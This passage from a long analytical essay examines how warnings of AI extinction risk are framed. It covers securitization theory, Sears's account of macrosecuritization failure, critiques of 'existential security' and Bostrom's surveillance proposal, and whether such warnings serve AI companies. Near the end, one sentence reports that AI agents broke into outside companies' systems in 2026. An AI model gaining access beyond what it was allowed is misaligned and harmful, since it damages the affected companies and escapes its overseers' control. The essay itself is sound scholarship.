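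The technical organisations mostly presented AI as a danger to all humanity. Securitization theorists call this macrosecuritization, meaning securitization on a global scale, with humanity or civilisation as the thing to be protected. The clearest examples were three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists. The statements referred to "humanity" and to "states" in the plural, and called for international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class them as risk-based macrosecuritization. They class the 22-word statement as threat-based because it raises extinction, conveys urgency and invokes nuclear war.

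That classification is debatable. The signatories of the 22-word statement ask for "mitigating the risk", identify no adversary and request no exceptional powers, while the scientists also warn of existential risks to humanity in one of their statements. The scientists' statements were long enough to describe a system of governance, so the two categories may partly reflect length. The coding also seems generous elsewhere. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that even articles rejecting the extinction scenario present humanity as the threatened object, but the example they quote mentions policymakers, regulations and "the real risks of these applications", not humanity.

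The "control" code appeared more than seven times as often with "risk" (106 times) as with "threat" (14 times), but this is partly because "risk" was about three times as common overall, with 1,135 codings against 383. The table adjusts for this by dividing each count by the total for "risk" or "threat".

| Code | Times with "risk" | Per 100 "risk" codings | Times with "threat" | Per 100 "threat" codings |
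|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 106 | 9.3 | 14 | 3.7 |
| Regulation | 66 | 5.8 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Security | 145 | 12.8 | 90 | 23.5 |
| Protection | 27 | 2.4 | 20 | 5.2 |
| Militarization | 27 | 2.4 | 11 | 2.9 |

After the adjustment, "control" is still about two and a half times as common alongside "risk" as alongside "threat", and "regulation" about three times, so the link between risk language and ordinary governance remains. "Security" is nearly twice as common alongside "threat". "Militarization" is almost equally common alongside both, which is weaker support than one might expect for the idea that threat language and military language go together. Comparing individual documents gives better evidence for that idea.

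The counts also can't show what a writer meant or whether the audience accepted a warning. "Control" might refer to arms control, export controls or people losing control of a machine, and a passage saying that control is impossible could get the same code as one demanding more of it. Long reports contribute far more codings than a single sentence does. The government texts were in the sample because they discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so it is unsurprising that most of them treat AI as a security matter. The article doesn't list all 25 texts or measure whether two people coding the same passage would agree, so the study would be hard for others to repeat.

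Both authors work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which also funded the research. They are therefore closer to the people who issue the warnings than to those who dismiss them, and they don't use securitization analysis to attack the idea of existential risk. They recommend moving from threat language to risk language and eventually to normal politics, because they think this approach lasts longer and makes international cooperation easier. Their affiliation is a reason to check how they classified statements by like-minded scientists, but readers don't have the material to do so, which is a larger problem than the affiliation itself.

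### Why warnings on behalf of humanity tend to fail

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, argue that security politics mostly happens between states and similar groups because they can easily cast one another as threats. It is difficult to find an audience for a threat to everyone. Unlike most nations, humanity has no government, army or rival, unless AI is counted as the rival.

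Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, developed a theory about this problem. In his doctoral dissertation, he asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to the whole species. He compared three cases: the attempt to place atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI since 2014. According to *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page that reprints his abstracts, he died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, the day after presenting a conference paper on the subject. The extinction statement came out about ten weeks later.

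Sears argues that no world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders weigh two competing stories about security. In one, the technology endangers everybody and states should restrain themselves together. In the other, a rival will get the technology first, so the nation has to win. Sears names three conditions that decide which story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups have over the state, and what leaders believe about the threats. When the conditions favour the national story, leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

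The theory fits the atomic case well. Many scientists wanted international control, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it and an arms race followed. But three cases are few for a theory with three conditions, and nobody knows yet how the AI case will turn out. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) conclude in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, and that researchers struggle to explain why because they neglect failed cases and improvise a different explanation for each.

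There are other possible explanations. In a master's thesis, *Climate Threats from Kyoto to Paris*, Douglas (2017) examined newspaper editorials and party platforms on climate change and found that the things they presented as threatened were mostly distant and abstract. Douglas thinks audiences don't feel strongly enough about such things to accept drastic measures. Climate change also lacks a clear enemy. The 22-word statement has both problems, and neither involves rivalry between great powers.

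Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of Sears's account but argue that national security measures sometimes protect everyone. A government worried about its own citizens might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make a pandemic less likely everywhere. A government that wants to stop China from copying American models might make companies guard them better, which would also keep them from terrorists. States gave up biological weapons programmes out of national self-interest before they negotiated the convention banning them. But a state that believes a rival is close to a decisive AI system might cut corners to get there first, or even bomb the rival's data centres. They think that how a government frames the threat and what it does about it matter most, and that the choice between nation and humanity as the referent object matters less.

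### Readings of "Situational Awareness"

The most discussed national version of the warning is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and founded an AI investment firm. He expects AI systems far more capable than people to arrive soon and writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the essay as national, threat-based securitization, with the "free world" as the referent object and China as the chief threat. The essay's wording is consistent with this classification, as it uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times.

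Writers on existential risk have used Sears's theory to criticise the essay. They argue that Aschenbrenner presents a race with China as a fact when he is helping to cause it, because officials who believe in a race will start competing. They also object that he dismisses a pause in a few words. They say that once national survival seems to depend on being first, a government will find it very hard to slow down later, even with a comfortable lead.

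Aschenbrenner's defenders can fairly reply that he does think the technology is dangerous, and that he wants a lead of a year or two partly so that researchers have time to make it safe. They can also reply that if China would race whatever Americans wrote, refusing to race would not produce cooperation. Sears's theory can't settle this disagreement, which depends on how Chinese leaders would respond to an offer of mutual restraint and on the technical question of how quickly researchers can learn to control very capable systems.

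American officials have adopted similar language. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a social media post by the Department of Energy: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". This is what Sears's theory would predict at a time of rivalry, though it does not show that Aschenbrenner persuaded anyone. The department was citing the bomb as a race that America had won, whereas the signatories of 2023 had cited nuclear war as a shared danger.

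### Apocalyptic language about weapons

Related research examines end-of-the-world language in debates about weapons that select and attack targets with little human involvement. This subject is narrower than the loss-of-control argument, although the vocabulary overlaps. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* describes weapons beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility so far, and argues that people fill the gap in their knowledge with imagination.

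*Apocalyptic imaginaries* compares how people talk about military AI and about nuclear weapons. They describe both technologies as a potential catastrophe and as something no state can survive without. The article finds two ideas in both debates: that these weapons are exceptional, and that people can control them. It argues that these ideas increasingly steer governments towards managing risks and preventing the spread of weapons, and away from disarmament or bans. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, by contrast, recommend risk management as the moderate and cooperative option. Someone who thinks a technology should not exist will see the same policy as a way of accepting it.

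The political theorist Elke Schwarz calls such stories "techno-eschatology", after the branch of theology that deals with the end of the world. The notes to the podcast episode *Military AI and the Rise of Apocalyptic Narratives with Elke Schwarz* raise the question of what political possibilities end-times stories shut down. The military writer Ben Zweibelson uses the same word approvingly. In *The Future of War and the Arrival of Techno-Eschatology*, published by the US Marine Corps University's press, Zweibelson (2026) predicts that AI will exceed human ability within a decade and calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy". He wants the "Free World" to build such AI first and also to avert the existential risks that would remain after it won the race. In his argument the danger to humanity and the danger from a rival reinforce each other, which doesn't fit easily with Sears's two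 competing stories.

Whether apocalyptic language closes off policies depends on the case. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped to build public support for arms control, and that governments often regulate only after people grasp the scale of a danger. If so, frightening language has sometimes helped to produce the kind of agreement that critics accuse it of preventing. Researchers would need to compare similar debates with and without such language to find out how much difference it makes, and the field is not yet well equipped to do this. *Interrogating the imaginary turn* (Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts, 2026) surveys security research on "imaginaries", the concept that Oldenburg and Papyshev applied to AI manifestos, and finds that scholars have paid little attention to methods for studying them.

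### Setting aside whether the threat is real

Securitization theorists have reasons for leaving open whether a threat is real. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's view that being a security matter is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". A government can choose whether to hand a disease to doctors or to soldiers. A political scientist can study that choice without knowing virology, and can use the same method on real and imaginary dangers. In Wæver's approach, people also remain responsible for how they respond to a threat. A president who suspends civil liberties can't claim that the threat left no alternative, because other societies have met similar threats without doing so.

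Unlike a will, a warning can be wrong about the facts. Someone who shouts "fire" in a theatre starts an evacuation whether or not there is a fire, but whether the shout helps or harms people depends on whether the theatre is burning. Analysts who only describe a warning's effects can ignore whether it is true. Most also judge those effects, and Baele and Thomson note that the field generally regards securitization as harmful to democratic politics. An analyst who says that an exceptional measure does more harm than good needs some estimate of the harm it would prevent. When Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend patient regulation, they assume that the danger leaves enough time for it, which the fourth premise of the loss-of-control argument puts in doubt.

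Analysts can also exaggerate the power of words. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, which uses securitization theory to study 44 documents, concludes that political choices will determine the future of AI more than technical capabilities will. That may be true, but reading documents about AI cannot show it, because the documents contain little evidence about what AI systems will be able to do.

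Scholars who want states to protect humanity tend to abandon that neutrality. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, describes the nuclear threat to the state as "symbolic" and the threat to the species as "objective". In 2020, before he finished his dissertation, Sears proposed "existential security", a policy centred on humankind's survival, which Hobson and Corry (2023) questioned in *Existential security*. Even Sears's definition of failure requires a view about the facts. He holds that macrosecuritization fails when a credible speaker warns of a threat to humanity and states do not do enough to reduce the danger. Judging what would have been enough requires an estimate of how great the danger was, and for AI that estimate depends on the four premises.

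## Who is meant by "humanity", and who would protect it

In *Existential Security* (2020), an article in the journal *Global Policy*, Sears proposed a way for states to protect humanity, before he studied why they fail to do so. The fullest criticism of extinction warnings from within security studies responds to this proposal.

Sears was concerned with dangers that people create and that could bring down civilisation or even cause human extinction. A tribute on the journal's website, *Nathan Sears*, lists nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Governments already had two ways of thinking about security, and Sears thought neither was adequate. National security protects the state, while human security protects individuals from dangers such as hunger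 and violence. He warned that national security could even make the danger worse. For example, a government that fears a rival's engineered virus may develop its own, adding a second danger for everyone.

Existential security would instead make the survival of humankind the purpose of security policy. In a companion article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears called humanity's capacity to destroy itself a material "revolution" in international politics. An army that could destroy any enemy used to make a country safer, but an arsenal that could destroy civilisation also endangers the country that owns it. Sears still kept the Copenhagen School's idea of security as protection from threats to survival, and thought its logic was the same whether a country or a species was in danger.

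### Hobson and Corry's objections

Hobson and Corry doubt that the logic carries over. They credit Sears with one of the first serious attempts to say what security means in the study of existential risk, where most researchers had assumed that security was a good thing. Tom Hobson was writing from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field. They mention AI only in passing, in a sentence about the British prime minister Rishi Sunak meeting AI industry leaders in 2023 to discuss existential risks.

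Critical security scholars object first to treating humanity as a single thing to be protected. People have long fought over who counts as human, and colonisers classed some peoples as "savages" who belonged with nature. The word also hides differences among the people it includes. A warning that humanity is endangering itself with AI covers both a data labeller in Nairobi and the head of an AI company, though only the company head decides what to build.

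Another objection rests on the distinction between threats and risks, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also draw. Police can end a threat by arresting someone who is making a dangerous virus. But the conditions that make such a virus possible, including laboratories, published research and everyone with training in biology, never go away. Hobson and Corry fear that a government that treats these conditions as an emergency will have no natural point to stop. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, by contrast, recommend risk language as the milder option. Both views could be right, since risk language may lead to ordinary safety rules when regulators use it and to permanent emergency measures when security services do.

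Hobson and Corry's last objection is historical. Wæver based securitization theory on how states used the word "security" in the twentieth century, especially after the United States began replacing talk of war with talk of national security around 1940. He opposed applying the word more widely partly because doing so might spread a habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them". Hobson and Corry think Sears took the same risk on a larger scale, because if "us" means all of humanity, "them" may become whichever people or governments refuse to cooperate.

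Hobson and Corry conclude that existential security is itself a securitizing move. They draw on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. Somebody would have to define humanity, decide what endangers it and choose the emergency measures, which would give them something like sovereign power over people who had never elected them. Hobson and Corry expect this role to fall to a "global security elite" that would work within existing international hierarchies and extend them. They point out that liberal states have often justified wars and interventions as protecting human life.

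They present this as a danger, but say existential security might also produce collective measures the world needs. Their main example of where such thinking leads is a philosophy paper, and they don't describe any government that has taken exceptional powers in the name of existential risk.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work did much to found the study of existential risk, was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In it, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

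He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain eight thousand of them. It would be hopeless to try to ban the materials or keep the method secret for long.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals, no world authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few destructive ones. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than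 half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom considers remedies such as slowing dangerous research, changing people's motives and restricting access to materials. He thinks they would help in some cases but could not protect civilisation in general, which would take very effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send the police or a drone. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He says the governance could in theory come from a single superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

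Hobson and Corry probably chose this example because the danger is an invention that nobody has made yet, so the authorities would have to watch everyone. Bostrom writes that, if one malicious person could cause a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused surveillance because it valued privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community". Wæver warned about this division into "us" and "them".

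But Hobson and Corry go too far when they say that Bostrom advocates these measures. He calls the hypothesis an open question, warns that despots could misuse surveillance and does not judge overall whether it would be worth having. His critics have some grounds for their reading, since Bostrom says that his argument gives people a reason to support stronger surveillance, though other reasons might outweigh it. He also argues that a system might have to be in place before a danger appears, because there might be only hours or days of warning. Bostrom admits that a system on standby could fall into the wrong hands even if no black ball ever turned up.

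The Panopticon is also a poor guide to what preventing a loss of control of AI would require, because it is meant for dangers that almost anyone could cause. As long as the most capable AI systems require enormous data centres, only a few companies and governments can build them, and inspectors could watch the data centres rather than private homes. In a footnote, Bostrom discusses a race to build superintelligent machines, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He classes this as a conflict between powerful rivals, a kind of problem he is unsure domestic surveillance would help with at all. Global governance would matter much more, so Hobson and Corry's question about who would govern still applies. If dangerous systems could one day run on cheap hardware, the case for watching everyone would return.

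### What emergency powers do

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, provide more evidence than Hobson and Corry, who cite them. They were also insiders, as Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom and Luke Kemp at the same Cambridge centre as Hobson. They consider the study of extinction vital but think its most influential approach relies on the moral views of a small, powerful minority.

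Their main contribution to the security critique is the idea of response risk, the chance that a measure against catastrophe does serious damage itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worldwide surveillance system has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a permanent global dictatorship, and that such a dictatorship would be as bad as extinction. The system is then worth building only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than two percentage points, even before counting the money spent and the privacy lost. Price's argument that a precaution can be worthwhile against a small probability of disaster still holds, but the precaution's own dangers have to be weighed against its benefits.

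Cremer and Kemp think governments are prone to a "Stomp Reflex", using emergencies to strengthen their authority and hide it from scrutiny. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still underpinned much of American surveillance twenty years later. Fear of nuclear war led Americans to accept extreme military secrecy and to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments may use more powers when a disaster is going badly in ways those measures miss. The two American cases are better evidence that emergency powers outlast emergencies than that they make people less safe.

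They also ask who would run the protective system. The main creators of catastrophic hazards, whom they call "Agents of Doom", are military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states, and these often control surveillance too. This shows how the problem that worries Hobson and Corry could arise. If a government relied on the leading AI companies to detect dangerous AI, it would depend on the firms with the most to lose from reporting it honestly.

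Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers who fear new technologies so rarely propose stopping them. They reject the assumption that every useful technology will eventually be built, and cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States used it as a weapon in the Vietnam War, but a 1976 convention against its hostile use seems to have curtailed further research. They complain that Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, considers AI the biggest danger of the coming century but recommends research into safer AI over delaying or halting development. This complaint is now out of date, because the signatories of the March 2023 letter asked for a pause and MIRI wants a global "off switch". On this point, the critics' argument supports some of the people warning about AI. However, a ban would need inspectors, and somebody would have to decide what to do about a country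 that broke it.

Their own remedy is more democracy, through a more diverse field of researchers and assemblies of ordinary citizens that discuss policies before governments adopt them. They cite mathematical work suggesting that diverse groups can solve problems more accurately than groups whose members are individually better at solving them. They also cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and that citizens often avoid risks more than their governments do. They expect voters to act as a fail-safe against extreme measures.

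Frightened voters may be less reliable. An elected legislature passed the Patriot Act, and Bostrom predicts that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Cremer and Kemp could answer that a citizens' assembly with time to hear evidence differs from a legislature voting six weeks after an attack. If so, the assembly needs to meet before the emergency, and Bostrom makes the same point about the timing of surveillance.

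### Do these critics deny the danger?

Hobson and Corry criticise researchers for treating existential risks as plain facts, but they never argue that AI systems will remain weak, harmless or easy to correct. Their criticism is about how people come to describe something as a risk, and it gives no reason to reject any of the four premises of the loss-of-control argument.

Cremer and Kemp come closer, saying that the story of how AI would cause extinction is "far from complete". They also doubt that a survey of machine learning researchers, which Ord used for his estimate, can show whether AI is an existential risk. These objections weaken the evidence for the danger but don't show that the danger isn't real. Cremer and Kemp also dispute that developers must build very capable systems, but developers may still choose to build them. Elsewhere they call the development of advanced AI "a particularly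 existentially risky course of action". A reader persuaded by these critics should want to know more about any proposed remedy, especially who would run it and how people could end it.

### Whose world would end?

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask whose world people have in mind when they predict its end. They examine popular writing by scientists, political scientists and journalists about human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological collapse. They describe the visions of apocalypse in this writing as white, and contrast them with futures imagined by Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. They argue that these writers present one group's fears as everyone's fate. A warning that climate change will bring everyone the same end, for example, omits that poorer countries will suffer its worst effects.

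This kind of reading can show whose losses writers dwell on and whom they leave out, but not how likely a catastrophe is. It also raises the question of whether some peoples' worlds have already ended. Bostrom himself suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black ball for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The example supports Mitchell and Chaudhury, because these peoples suffered a catastrophe that the rest of humanity did not. It also gives some support to people who fear advanced AI, because it shows how badly a society can fare against a much more powerful force that doesn't share its aims.

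A straightforward reply to the objection about humanity is that if an AI system that nobody could stop killed every human being, it would kill people of every class and country, regardless of whom earlier generations had counted as human. People don't need a common identity to share that danger. Cremer and Kemp accept much of this, since they think most people would agree on avoiding extinction and expect more disagreement about which futures are worth protecting. Hobson and Corry discuss a related hope of the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, that an awareness of common humanity could come before politics and unite people against global threats. They call this "(perhaps) desirable" but answer that anyone who speaks for the whole species does so from a particular place in an unequal world. They also insist that people differ in how exposed they are to extreme risks and how responsible they are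 for producing them.

The argument that people are unequally exposed to AI risk is weakest for extinction, which would leave no survivors. It is stronger for lesser disasters, from which rich countries might recover faster. Responsibility for the risk is unequal in either case, because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems.

The language of existential security can also be used against those who already hold power. In a later article on nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones argues that the American-led international order has maintained nuclear deterrence and left humanity in a state of emergency. But powerful governments are less likely to adopt this version of existential security than one that gives them new authority. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combines protection with hierarchy. It recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires its other members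 to do without such weapons. Those other members are probably safer than they would be in a world with fifty nuclear powers, but they still live with the arsenals of the five. A treaty that limited advanced AI could put countries with no leading developers in the same position. They would then have good reason to want both the treaty and a say in who is exempt from it.

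## Do warnings of lost control serve AI companies?

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI while competing to build more capable systems. Many critics infer that the warnings must benefit the companies somehow. They have suggested at least four ways, and often combine several in one paragraph. The warnings might advertise the product, win support for rules that shut out smaller rivals, make the companies look like the only ones competent to manage AI, or justify a national race against China.

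These are functional complaints in Geuss's sense, and any one of them could be true without the others. Warnings can work as advertising without leading to any new law, and a law can keep rivals out even if it frightens customers.

### Four ways a warning could pay

The best-known claim is probably that these warnings serve as advertising. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, the linguist Emily Bender described its letter as "just dripping with AI hype", according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, developed the point, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because people can use it to override almost any objection. For example, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that people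 won't coordinate to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing so. AI Now adds that talk of imminent AGI keeps investors paying for computing power, and that warnings of existential risk often have the same effect because they also make flawed systems seem all-powerful.

Schmidt was making a promise, though, and a promise attracts money more directly than a warning does. Someone who warns that a product might kill its buyers has to impress investors more than he alarms them. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads the journalism team at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril takes this as a sign of how radical the AI companies' strategy is, but it could equally be a sign that frightening people is usually bad for business.

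David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the claim about rivals in 2025. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a market leader shapes the rules to protect itself. The usual mechanism is a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a smaller company's sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compulsory audit costs $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of its sales on the audit, while a start-up with $40 million in sales would spend 50%.

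A freeze on AI development could favor the companies that already lead. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute in the United Arab Emirates that develops open-source AI, said in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that his institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that in a freeze whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, feared that smaller companies would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Bellamy's and Bedoya's objections apply only to a freeze that binds every company. If one leading company stops by itself, its rivals could catch up. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down.

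O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, that AI companies have cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians". In his account, Sam Altman's message is that somebody will build AGI, so it had better be people responsible enough to handle it. That role conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and a few people making the decisions. Kayser-Bril similarly claims that executives could use talk of future danger to argue that only the makers of these systems could control them.

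Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the claim about companies' talk of a national race. She says that when companies present themselves as protagonists in a crusade for civilisation, it is "simply a cover for these companies to concentrate even more power and funding". Anyone who asks them to account for their products then seems to be harming the nation. But a company can talk this way without mentioning loss of control.

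In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations use a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify lower safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable. This is a serious complaint, but people who fear losing control of AI have good reason to share it, since they too want outsiders to set strict limits.

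### A plan, a belief or an opportunity

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril opens with that meeting and allows that AI executives might have held a similar one in the spring of 2023. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how powerful the story of existential risk was and used it. O'Sullivan goes further and calls the shift of attention "neither accidental nor benign".

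O'Sullivan infers the intention mostly from who benefits and from the gap between what executives say and what they do. His best case is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while most of the directors who had removed him left. O'Sullivan concludes that it was all about profit. The episode shows that a nonprofit board could not control a company in which Microsoft had invested billions. But the board's complaint was about honesty, so the dispute did not force anyone to choose between a profitable system and a safe one.

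Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks a warning can be sincere and self-serving at once. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Karpf writes of Amodei, "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying." But Karpf also thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

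If Karpf is right, proving that Amodei is sincere would not answer the functional complaint. But critics who say that warnings circulate *because* they help AI companies have to show that the companies benefit and describe a process by which that benefit keeps people repeating the warnings. Biologists can say that Arctic hares are white because white fur hides them, since natural selection provides such a process. Hares that are easier to see are caught by foxes more often and leave fewer young.

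A deliberate plan would be one such process, and so would the opportunism Kayser-Bril describes. Other processes don't involve cynicism. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) proposes a feedback loop in venture capital. Nobody can check a claim about the distant transformation of civilisation today, so it can attract money for years. The money makes the claim look more credible, which attracts more money. Investors who back projects that promise to safeguard humanity can also present a gamble as a duty. The paper is theoretical and draws on industry leaders' statements, which can't show whether investors would have invested less if nobody had mentioned danger.

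Recruitment may be a better candidate for how warnings serve AI companies. In a later essay, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks new employees to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The same process could sustain warnings. A company that warns of danger would attract engineers who are worried about it, and their skill would help the company grow while they sincerely continued the warnings. thezvi suspects that some applicants praise safety mainly to get the job. If so, the process would partly select for people who say the right things.

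O'Sullivan describes another process without labelling it as such. Donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, have paid for AI safety research and helped to place people in government. This may explain much of how the idea spread, but the donors shared the belief, so their funding doesn't show that the idea spread because it helped companies. Kayser-Bril suggests that politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias, but this doesn't show it either, because a vivid story can spread whether or not anyone profits from it.

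### What each hypothesis predicts

Nearly any statement from an AI company can be made to look self-interested after the fact, so the table sets out in advance what each hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis in the last row can be true alongside any of the others.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Firms that profit from AI warn loudly, above all when they need money | Firms that need money play the danger down |
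| Warnings win rules against rivals | Leading firms back rules that cost smaller firms more | A leading firm accepts a cost that lets rivals catch up |
| Warnings make firms look like the only guardians | Firms prefer voluntary promises and inspectors of their own choosing | Firms ask for outsiders who can overrule them |
| Warnings justify a national race | People who warn also demand speed or measures against China | They ask for restraint at home as well |
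| Company leaders believe the warnings | They warned before it paid, and accept losses they could avoid | They drop promises that become expensive |

### What executives have said

If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, we would expect the heads of the biggest technology companies to issue them often. At the end of 2024, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, and all nine had gained from the AI boom. Of the people then running them, only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

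Most of the others had dismissed the idea or avoided it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven. He may have profited from it more than anyone, since his company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips used to train large models. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning when he said in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, though the interviewer took him to mean disinformation. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

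This is strong evidence that "Big Tech" did not invent the warnings, but weaker evidence about the specialised companies that did warn, because OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Microsoft, had to persuade investors to finance them for years before they made a profit.

Altman's warnings became quieter as OpenAI's need for money grew, which is the opposite of what the advertising hypothesis predicts. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no such product to advertise, although the warning may have helped him recruit for OpenAI later that year. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention the possibility, even though OpenAI needed more money that year than ever before. Amodei changed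 his emphasis too. In October 2024 he published a long essay on the benefits of AI, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". By then, both men seem to have either seen that reputation as bad for business or become more hopeful.

The pattern broke down in 2026. By late September, Amodei, Altman, Musk, Nadella and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were all saying they supported slowing down, according to WKAR. Nadella's position in particular has moved a long way since 2023, though this support doesn't mean that they all expect extinction. One explanation is that the evidence changed, because AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems that summer. Another is that incentives changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares, the public was turning against AI and regulation looked more likely. Both changes happened within a few months, so we can't tell from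 the timing which mattered more.

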